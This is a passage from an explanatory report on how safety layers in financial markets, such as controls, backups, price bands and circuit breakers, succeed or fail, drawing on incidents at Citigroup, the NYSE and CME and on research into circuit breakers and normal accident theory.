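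Human monitoring worked less well than the controls. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. A second team's monitor filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

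A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank had never added it in London. Staff had also loosened another control in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, so that it suspended sales of a stock after a price move of 15 per cent instead of 5. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Such tests can miss the interactions between systems that Perrow worried about.

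Alarms need upkeep even when they work. A power fault disrupted a Nasdaq system for detecting market abuse in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026). Nasdaq restored the alerts, but users said the tools for testing and calibrating them were still giving trouble.

### A backup left running

The NYSE keeps a backup trading system at a separate data centre. On the evening of 23 January 2023 staff switched it on for maintenance. Afterwards they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) describes what followed.

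At about 11 p.m. an automatic check on the backup failed, both because the maintenance was unfinished and because the backup was still on. Staff knew about the unfinished maintenance, assumed it explained the failure, and marked the check as passed.

During the night both systems tried to connect to the official price feed, and the backup connected first for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities. It sent leftover quotes with a price of zero, which the feed published. Another NYSE system read these quotes from the feed and recorded that the securities had already had a quote that day. The main system therefore treated their opening auctions as finished. An opening auction gathers orders from many traders and finds a single price at which to start the day.

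Other alerts soon showed staff that the backup was running. They shut it down and restarted the main system, which cleared the main system's memory. But the system that had read the quotes still held the false record and supplied it again. At 9:30 a.m. the exchange began trading the 2,824 securities without auctions.

This affected another safeguard, the price bands that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash, which act as a circuit breaker for a single share. According to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the bands, exchanges may not trade a share outside a range around its average price over the previous five minutes. The range is usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for others. If buying or selling pressure holds the price at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

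The day's first trade normally sets the first price band. Suppose a $50 share opens with a stray trade at $40. A 5 per cent band then runs from $38 to $42, so buyers willing to pay $50 can pay no more than $42, and trading pauses. Pauses like this hit 84 securities almost immediately. Exchange staff confirmed that the pauses had followed the rules but did not ask why the bands were wrong. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational. Staff learned 21 minutes later that auctions were missing.

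The NYSE and other exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades, and the NYSE paid members over $5.77 million for their losses. In March 2026 the NYSE agreed to a $9 million penalty. Without the backup, none of this would have happened. The overnight check did detect the problem, but people dismissed its result. The misplaced bands passed the error on, but the pauses helped to correct it by giving the exchange a chance to reopen the 84 securities with proper auctions.

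Several of the NYSE's repairs added safety layers. Staff now need a second person's approval to mark a failed check as passed, and a new check confirms that the backup is off. The exchange also changed the main system to keep its own record of which auctions have taken place. This last repair removes the link that carried the false information, so it should also work against faults unrelated to the backup.

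### Price bands with the wrong prices

On the morning of 3 June 2024, the price bands themselves were faulty. The Consolidated Tape Association, which runs the official feed for NYSE-listed shares, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the fault might have come from a new software release. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reports that the exchange mistakenly halted about 40 stocks. About a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, then worth about $622,000 each, went through at $185.10. A correct 10 per cent band would have blocked any trade below about $560,000.

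The association ended this part of the trouble by switching to a backup data centre, which was still running the previous version of the software. A backup running the new version would probably have had the same fault.

The halt in Berkshire's shares lasted almost two hours and caused a second problem. The feed still showed $185 as the last price, and small investors placed orders to buy at any price, apparently hoping to get shares at $185. When trading resumed, the price was $648,000. It reached $741,971 within 98 seconds, then dropped by more than $100,000 in a few seconds.

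The price bands, now working, allowed the surge because they follow recent trades. With a reference price of $648,000, a 10 per cent band allows trades up to $712,800. Trades near that limit raise the average of recent prices, and the band moves up with it. For a trade at $741,971 to be within the band, the reference price must have risen to about $674,500.

Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the highest-priced trades. The exchanges replied that they could not, because their rules forbid cancelling trades inside the bands. The bands had switched off an older safeguard that would have caught the error, a rule that let exchanges review trades more than 3 per cent away from a fair price. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and put its own loss at about $48 million in its *IBKR Trading Notice* of June 2024.

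In *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, the firm's chief executive, Galik (2024), asked the SEC to give exchanges back their discretion over which trades stand. He argues, much as Perrow does, that modern markets are too complex and interconnected for anyone to foresee every cause of a false price. Galik had millions of dollars at stake, and his letter does not address the fact that some buyers held back in the Flash Crash because they were unsure which trades would stand. A fixed rule removes that doubt, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a case that the rule does not cover.

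### A backup that stayed idle

CyrusOne owns CME Group's main data centre in Aurora, near Chicago. In late November 2025, before freezing weather, workers there did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers, and the cooling system became overloaded. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) also reports CME's account that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and several chillers failed.

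CyrusOne first told clients about the trouble at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME halted its markets at about 8:40 that evening, Chicago time. It had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because the information it had suggested a short outage. The markets stayed shut for more than 10 hours.

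Waiting for a repair can be reasonable at first. Suppose that switching sites would take two hours, and that nine outages in ten last half an hour while the tenth lasts ten hours. The average outage then lasts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 hours, so waiting is better. But if the market is still down after half an hour, the outage must be a long one with nine and a half hours left, so switching is better. An exchange that keeps expecting a repair soon may never reconsider. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME sent clients a series of emails promising a fix in the "near term".

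The outage affected markets that did not depend on the Aurora building. Some currency dealers use CME futures to set their own prices, and FX Markets' *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that at least one withdrew all its quotes. A portfolio manager told Doherty and colleagues that trading in US government bonds was noticeably thinner. But the outage happened on the day after Thanksgiving, when American trading is slow, and futures opened normally on Sunday evening.

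CyrusOne responded by adding backup cooling and engineers and introducing new cold-weather procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). The procedures probably matter more, because extra chillers help when one breaks down, but staff can disable several at once by making the same mistake on each. CME had major outages again on 27 January and 25 February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026).

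A later failure was milder because other venues were available. On 15 October 2026 a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, knocked out feeds of American share prices. Holloway (2026) reports in *Nasdaq network disruption hits US equities data feeds* that share prices still rose that day. Many exchanges trade the same American shares, whereas CME's main futures have few alternatives.

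An exchange that rarely uses its backup has little reason to trust it. On 3 December 2026 India's market regulator ordered exchanges to practise switching to their backup sites within a single day, according to Prokerala's *SEBI tightens disaster recovery norms for exchanges* (2026). The drills must last at least four hours, with realistic trading volumes, on days when the market is closed. Closed days are a sensible choice, but Knight's weekend test and the NYSE's evening maintenance also took place outside trading hours, and both caused damage when the market next opened because someone had failed to restore everything to its normal state.

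### Protection at someone else's expense

Some safeguards move a loss to somebody else. Crypto exchanges offer futures with high leverage, and when a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange closes the position. If it cannot get a good enough price, an insurance fund covers the shortfall. If the fund is too small, many exchanges use automatic deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side.

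Suppose Ann owns 10 coins worth $100 each and has sold futures on 10 coins to protect herself against a fall in price. Bob has bought the same futures, and his collateral runs out at $85. The price falls to $80 before anyone will take over his position. The exchange closes Ann's futures against Bob's at $85. She makes $150 on them instead of $200, so she covers the $50 that Bob could not pay. She has also lost her protection, so a further fall to $70 would cost her $100. If she borrowed to buy the coins, she may then have to sell them, perhaps on another exchange.

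This happened on a large scale on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs of 100 per cent on Chinese goods. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures across crypto exchanges in about a day. Hyperliquid, one of the largest exchanges for such futures, used automatic deleveraging and reported afterwards that it had stayed online with no unpaid losses. The safeguard therefore served its main purpose of protecting the exchange, whose failure would have hurt every customer. Traders who were using futures only to bet on a fall suffered little, because they took most of their profit near the bottom. The harm fell on careful traders like Ann, whose two positions offset each other's risk until one was closed.

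### Sagan on redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied close calls with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he examined proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra protection can make such sites less safe.

A added safety device can itself cause a disaster. Sagan's book describes how an American B-52 bomber used to circle the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base was still there if the radar went silent. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, the backup would have created convincing signs of the attack it was supposed to rule out. The NYSE's backup caused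 a similar problem on a smaller scale when it falsely indicated that the auctions were over.

Sagan also describes shirking, in which people take less care because they know others are checking. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 90 per cent of errors working alone. Together they should miss 1 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only 70 per cent, they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is barely better than the 10 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss. Citigroup had two groups watching for trouble, and neither alerted the trader. This looks like shirking, though the covering desk normally watched clients' orders and may not have known what to look for.

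The remaining danger is that safety devices can make people overconfident, as radar did with the captains who sped up in fog. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in unusually cold weather partly because each booster joint had a second rubber seal. The cold stiffened both seals. There is less evidence of overconfidence in markets. Citigroup's trader may have trusted the system to catch a serious error, but a simpler explanation, based on the FCA's account, is that the screen showed the expected number.

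### When another layer helps

We can use the earlier arithmetic to estimate when a layer is worth having. Suppose a dangerous order arrives once in 100 trading days, each layer misses 1 per cent of such orders, a tenth of those misses come from a cause shared by all the layers, and each layer also trips falsely once in 100 days. With one layer, an accident happens about every 40 years. Adding a second layer increases the interval to about 370 years and causes roughly 112 extra false trips for every accident it prevents. Adding a third increases it only to about 400 years and causes some 12,500 extra false trips per accident prevented. The second layer is therefore worth having if an accident costs more than about 112 false trips, and the third only if an accident costs more than about 12,500.

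Making two layers more different protects far better than adding a third. If the share of failures with a common cause falls from 10% to 1%, both layers fail together about 2 times in 10,000 instead of 11. This is why the second data centre helped in June 2024 and the Citigroup layers that relied on missing data did not.

A false trip does more harm when the part it stops is tightly coupled to the rest of the market. American price bands paused trading in single shares 10,763 times in 2025, or about 43 times a day, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, and the rest of the market carried on. The 15-second wait filters out most minor disturbances, since only 11 per cent of the occasions when a price reached the edge of its band ended in a pause. A firm can reduce false trips further by using three devices and requiring two to agree. If the devices are independent, and each fails to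 trip 1 per cent of the time and trips falsely 1 per cent of the time, the group makes each mistake about 3 times in 10,000. This precaution matters much more for a device that pulls a large trader out of many markets at once than for one that pauses a single share.

An extra safety layer is most likely to help when it does not depend on the data, software or staff behind the existing layers, and when its own mistakes stay small. A hard limit on the total value of a basket nearly meets both conditions, because it needs only a price and a quantity and rejects a single order before that order reaches the market. A layer is likely to do harm when it feeds information back into the system it protects, forces others to trade, or adds a warning to a list that nobody reads. In those cases it is often better to remove a connection, as the NYSE did when it gave its main system its own record of the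 auctions.

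## Do circuit breakers calm markets or make falls worse?

Circuit breakers are probably the most studied safety layer in financial markets. Bookstaber recommended them, and in the Flash Crash the E-mini stopped falling when a circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. But a halt keeps people who need to sell from selling, and they may sell sooner if they expect one.

### How the halts work

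In the United States, a large enough fall in the S&P 500 index halts trading across the whole market. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's market regulator, ESMA, sets out the thresholds. A fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, but neither halts trading after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. Exchanges for shares, options and related futures all stop together.

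After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced price bands for individual shares, which can trigger a five-minute pause in trading. The bands are wider for very cheap shares, at 20 per cent or more.

South Korea has wider thresholds and longer halts. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the thresholds as 8, 15 and 20 per cent for the main share index, the KOSPI. The first two each halt trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. Exchanges in the European Union halt only individual securities, and about half of the exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined keep their thresholds secret.

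### The case for a pause

In a steep fall, would-be buyers often hold back because they can't tell what price they will get. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, built two models in which a crash can happen because traders lack information when they send an order. During a trading halt, buyers can find out how much is for sale before they commit.

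*Critical Market Crashes* notes that a halt also gives brokers time to reach their clients and collect more margin. Firms can also use the time to check whether a strange price is real. Fifteen minutes is enough for a phone call or a data check but seldom enough to arrange a loan. A short halt therefore reduces the coupling caused by fast machines more than the coupling caused by leverage.

The other argument is that markets can suffer runs, much as banks do. Investors may sell only because they expect others to sell and want to get out first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such runs. But a halt stops sellers who really need the cash as well as those who are panicking. Draus and Van Achter, in earlier work cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, concluded that halts do the most good when few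 traders are likely to have urgent needs.

A price threshold triggers a halt whether prices fall because of panic or bad news. If a share falls because the company is worth less, a halt only delays the fall. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examines a small stock market during the crash of October 1987. The market's halts reduced the initial loss and the backlog of sell orders the next morning, but had no effect on how far prices eventually fell.

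### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose a fund must raise cash by the end of the day. Selling gradually would cost it 0.3 per cent of the value of its shares, and selling at once would cost 1 per cent. If trading halted before the fund had sold gradually, it would lose a further 5 per cent. Selling gradually is cheaper on average only while the chance of a halt is below 14 per cent, since 0.3 + 0.14 × 5 = 1. Above that, the fund sells at once, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers a halt and makes one more likely for everyone else.

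Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that the prospect of a halt can enlarge price swings because traders bring their sales forward, which is known as the magnet effect. He also considered a rule that halts two linked markets, a large one and a smaller "satellite". As traders move to the satellite, price swings and liquidity increase there and decrease in the large market.

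In a 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang found a magnet effect in a model without panic. Its investors disagree about how much companies will pay out, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Normally the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. But when a breaker is about to close the market, the optimists must pay off their debt, because they couldn't sell if things got worse during the closure. The price must then fall to what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

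Chen and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a circuit breaker adds most to volatility when pessimists own little of the wealth, because the price then drops further when the breaker trips. Suppose optimists value the market at 100 and pessimists value it at 80. If the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth, the ordinary price is 98, and the breaker makes it drop by 18, to 80. If each group owns half, the ordinary price is 90 and the drop is only 10. Investors can see the drop coming, so prices fall before the market reaches the threshold.

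The model also implies that regulators will underestimate how often a breaker will trip if they base its threshold on price swings from before it existed. They may therefore set the threshold too tight.

The draft's basic model keeps the market shut until the end of trading once the breaker trips, so it fits a closure for the day better than a 15-minute pause. The model also doesn't account for missing information or runs, the main reasons for having a breaker, so it estimates the harm from halts without most of the benefits. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when people trade mainly to share risk, and more good when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

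Chen and colleagues also tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. These findings fit the model, but they would also fit a market with no magnet effect. A 6 per cent fall brings the market close to the 7 per cent threshold, but days with falls that large are volatile anyway.

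A test by Brogaard and Roshak, which Guillaumie and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. The SEC introduced pauses for different groups of American shares at different times, so Brogaard and Roshak could compare shares with and without the rule. They found no magnet effect. Extreme price moves became rarer and milder, apparently because well-informed traders held back when a pause was near. Older studies that Guillaumie and colleagues review found some evidence of a magnet effect. In Taiwan, prices sped up towards their upper limits, but there were only weak signs of this at the lower limits. In India, trading sped up near the lower limits but not the upper ones. A study of Korean data also found a magnet effect.

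The difference may be due to how long sellers are locked in. Daily price limits like those these Asian markets used can keep a seller waiting until the next day, whereas an American pause lasts five minutes.

### China, 1997 and March 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit both thresholds, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2 per cent the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*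 that the halts had failed to steady the market.

Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were still fixed numbers of points on the Dow. The index had risen over the years, so the 350-point fall that stopped trading for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. was only 4.5 per cent. Prices dropped quickly once trading resumed, and at 3:30 p.m. the index reached the next threshold, which closed the market early.

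The current American rule, whose thresholds are much further apart, had its first real test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The index fell 7 per cent on four days, but the fall never reached 13 per cent.

| Rule | First threshold | Next threshold | Gap | After the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | Reached the next threshold both times |
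| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | Reached it in 24 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 points | Never reached it in four halts |

Chance explains part of this contrast. Suppose an index moves at random after a halt, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent over the remaining hour and a half of trading. It has about a 50 per cent chance of falling another 2 points at some point before the close, but less than a 5 per cent chance of falling another 6. With a gap as narrow as China's, the market will often reach the second threshold even if nobody is rushing to sell.

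The speed of the fall on 4 January is better evidence that the rule did harm. On the same assumptions, an index has less than a 2 per cent chance of falling 2 points in seven minutes. Investors may have been rushing to sell before the market closed for the day, as the magnet effect predicts, or sell orders may have built up during the halt. Either way, the halt would have contributed to the fall. But the evidence comes from two days in a market that was already falling, and nobody knows how it would have behaved without the rule.

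The American halts of 2020 did not stop prices from falling either. On 16 March the S&P 500 lost several more percentage points after trading resumed and closed 12 per cent down. Under China's rule, all four falls that triggered the American halts would have closed the market for the day. The wider gap between the American thresholds let investors keep trading while prices adjusted to the pandemic.

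Two accounts of that month disagree about whether the halts were useful. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that on average share prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Hui Chen, the MIT finance professor who led the work on the model, told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold, and that it probably would have been fine without the halts. Both could be right, since a halt can be harmless but unnecessary. The exchanges also have an interest in showing that their rules work, and Chen has an interest in defending the model.

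Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds where prices normally move more. He would also like them to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on the price level alone. Such a rule would be harder for investors to anticipate, though that would also make it harder for buyers to prepare for the reopening.

### Pauses in single shares

Halts in single shares are common enough to study statistically. Guillaumie and colleagues collected 8,896 halts from 20 European trading venues between April and December 2016. They excluded halts close to the start or end of the trading day and those that came soon before or after another, which left 4,250. They then compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it.

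After a halt, volatility fell by an average of 1.7 basis points, or 1.7 cents on a share worth 100 dollars. The spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, widened by 0.8 basis points, which made trading a little more expensive. In the first two minutes, the spread was 3.4 basis points wider than before the halt, and volatility had not yet fallen significantly.

On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the effects of halts looked much larger. Exchanges halted trading in individual shares about 1,250 times, and more than half of these halts came within ten minutes of another in the same share. Between the start and end of these clusters, volatility fell by 24 basis points and spreads narrowed by 60 basis points. But exchanges halt a share when its price is moving unusually fast, and most such bursts die down on their own. Guillaumie and colleagues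 acknowledge that they could not reliably tell what would have happened without the halts.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, came closer to answering that question. They studied Nasdaq order books after the exchanges introduced pauses in 2010, comparing changes in paused shares with changes in similar cases without a pause. Pauses helped traders find the right price during the break, but made prices more volatile and trading harder afterwards. They conclude that pauses do not cool markets off. This is compatible with the European figures, because volatility can be lower after a pause than before it and still be higher than it would have been without one.

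The European data also suggest that pauses help traders find the right price. Guillaumie and colleagues measured the gap between a share's later price and the price predicted from its movement before the halt. For large companies, the auction at the end of a halt closed about 30 per cent of this gap, compared with about 12 per cent for ordinary midday auctions, which take place on a fixed schedule.

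A halt in one share can also affect others. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues compared how other London shares traded when one share was halted and when one share's price moved almost far enough to trigger a halt. The halts made trading in the other shares easier and less volatile. In an earlier study that Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, Brugler and Linton found that a halt after a fall made trading worse in the halted share. If both results hold, these halts protect the wider market but worsen trading in the share that stops. However, Cui and Gozluklu found that American halts can pass volatility on to other shares.

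### Halts in linked markets

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent American shares down sharply when the market opened. The price bands then stopped trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*.

The price of an exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Trading halts interfere with this arbitrage. Suppose a fund's holdings were last valued at $100, of which $20 is in shares that have stopped trading. If those shares could reopen 10 per cent higher or lower, the holdings could be worth anything from $98 to $102, and an arbitrageur who buys the fund at $99 may lose money. If trading in the fund itself stops, arbitrageurs cannot buy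 it even when its price is well below the value of its holdings.

Another safeguard had made the opening worse. Félez Viñas and Hagströmer explain that a price collar, which limits how far the price in an opening auction may move, kept prices from adjusting fully. The remaining pressure spilled over into ordinary trading, where the price bands apply. So the collar, meant to prevent wild prices at the opening, helped to trigger halts a few minutes later. The SEC put some of the blame on investors who had placed orders to sell at any price. Its staff also pointed to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to the law firm Katten.

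When the main European exchange for a share halts trading, smaller venues that trade the same share often stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on those venues collapsed too, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. They call this a "hidden" halt. In practice, the main exchange's rule seems to determine when the others can trade. European exchanges still differ widely in how they set their breakers, even for the same securities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023).

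The American market-wide halt avoids both problems by stopping trading on every exchange at once. The trading firm Optiver judges in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that this coordination worked exceptionally well during regular hours in March 2020. The rule does not apply overnight, and this gap will matter more as exchanges extend their hours.

South Korea has a rule, called a sidecar, meant to stop arbitrageurs from carrying a sudden move in futures into the share market, as they did in the Flash Crash. When futures on the country's main share index move 5 per cent from the previous close and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in the direction of the move for five minutes. In program trading, computers send orders for many shares together. Individual investors can still trade shares, and futures trading continues.

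By late September 2026, Korea's sidecar had tripped 49 times that year on the main market, compared with 26 times in all of 2008 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). Rises may have triggered some of these, since the rule works in both directions. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that on 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until the full circuit breaker stopped the market. Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and that traders hurry to get theirs in beforehand. A simpler explanation is that too many of the sellers were not program traders, so the sidecar did not stop them. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, saw the falls as a correction that no safeguard could have prevented. The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999.

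### Reopening

How trading reopens after a halt may matter as much as the halt itself. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* compares two ways of reopening a share after a halt for company news. When traders had only five minutes to post quotes before the reopening, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When the share reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quotes, spreads did not change significantly and volatility rose much less. Investors also had a night to digest the news in the second case, so the longer quotation period may not explain the whole difference.

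Reopening with an auction helps because the first large seller cannot sell through a nearly empty order book. American market-wide halts end with a 5-minute auction period. Many European auctions end at a random moment, and exchanges can extend them if the price is still too far from the last price. In Milan, halts lasted at least 5 minutes and averaged 10, and some lasted 50.

On 6 November 2026, Korea's safeguards interacted awkwardly when trading reopened after a halt. The KOSPI fell more than 8 per cent within three minutes of the opening, after a fall in American technology shares, and the exchange used its circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The 20-minute halt began at 9:03, so with the auction it should have ended at about 9:33. A sidecar followed at 9:34, according to Xinhua's *S.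 Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The sidecar compares futures with the previous day's close, so it could trip without a new fall if futures stayed 5 per cent down for a minute after the halt. It was probably reacting to the same fall as the circuit breaker, and it kept program traders from selling just as buyers and sellers were trying to find a price.

Hong Kong restricts prices instead of halting trading, so the market doesn't need to reopen. When the price of a major share moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes, but only within a fixed band. Sellers have less reason to rush, because they can still trade as long as someone will buy within the band. But if the share is worth less than the bottom of the band, buyers will stay away, and sellers will be stuck much as they would be in a halt.

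## Can the theory be tested, and has automation made accidents more common?

Normal accident theory predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will have a serious accident sooner or later, but not when. An accident therefore seems to confirm the theory, while a long period without one may only mean that the accident is still to come. Partly for this reason, Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. They add that whether an accident counts as normal depends on how the analyst defines the system. The Flash Crash, for example, looks more like a normal accident if the system includes the share market than if it is the E-mini market alone. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, they argue, society does not act as though it were true, even if it is a truism.

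A numerical forecast can fail, however. If nuclear accidents had occurred at random at the rate Perrow forecast in 1981, about sixteen in five years, the chance of seeing five or fewer in that time would have been only about one in 700. Dropping the number made the theory harder to refute but less informative. One claim that can still be tested is that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled should have more system accidents than otherwise similar systems that are not.

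### Vague terms

That comparison requires measuring complexity and coupling. Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. He also thought the theory was wrong in some crucial respects, applied to very few accidents and was of little use for policy. Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare and not always the deadliest, so a regulator who wants to save lives might do better to start with ordinary negligence.

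Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), compared Perrow's chart with accident records. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous quadrant, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in over 60 years. Manufacturing is in the safest quadrant, yet refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The manufacturing example is wrong, because Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately, in the same quadrant as nuclear plants. Overall accident rates are also a poor test of a theory about system accidents, because they include accidents with well-understood causes, such as roof falls in mines, which can kill many people.

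Their complaint about the chart itself is harder to answer. Perrow gave each industry a single position, although engineers can design the same kind of plant with more or less slack. For example, he put space missions in the tightly coupled half, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents, and saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he did, the chart cannot be evidence that those positions cause accidents. The same doubt applies to Min and Borch's placement of automated markets, which they made after the Flash Crash.

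### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's definition of an accident requires something to fail. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, a sensor produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their specifications.

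They prefer to treat accidents as failures of control. In their approach, an analyst lists the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and asks who or what enforces each one. Every controller, whether a person or a program, relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process. Waddell & Reed's algorithm, for instance, had a very simple model of the E-mini market, in which heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. Knight Capital's staff wrongly believed their new code was at fault.

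This approach suits market accidents in which most parts work as designed, and it points to a specific repair, such as a better signal for the algorithm. But it is no easier to refute than Perrow's theory, because any accident shows that control was inadequate. Leveson and colleagues also note that engineers do not regard coupling and complexity as independent, because links between parts produce complicated interactions. This is a problem for Perrow's chart, which gives each its own axis, but it agrees with Bookstaber's view that leverage increases both.

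### Tests in refineries and a laboratory

Researchers had tested the theory very few times since 1984, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). The main attempt was Frederick Wolf's study of American refineries, which Sammarco describes in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, the largest number of different states the plant could be in.

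Such an index grows very quickly as control points are added. In a simplified version, a plant with ten control points, each reading low, normal or high, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states. A plant with twenty has about 3.5 billion, far more than anyone could write instructions for.

Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he looked more closely at coupling in 70 refineries between 1993 and 1997. He used a refinery's available resources as an indicator of its slack, and found a link with how often it released hazardous substances. If there were no real link, a result that strong would turn up in about one in 100 studies. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry. Banks' capital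 buffers are a close parallel to a refinery's slack.

These results support the theory's prediction better than its explanation. A refinery with twice as many pipes and valves will have about twice as many leaks, even if every leak is a simple component failure. A refinery short of money may also have more leaks because it skimps on maintenance. To separate these explanations, someone would have to sort the releases into system accidents and component failure accidents. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries.

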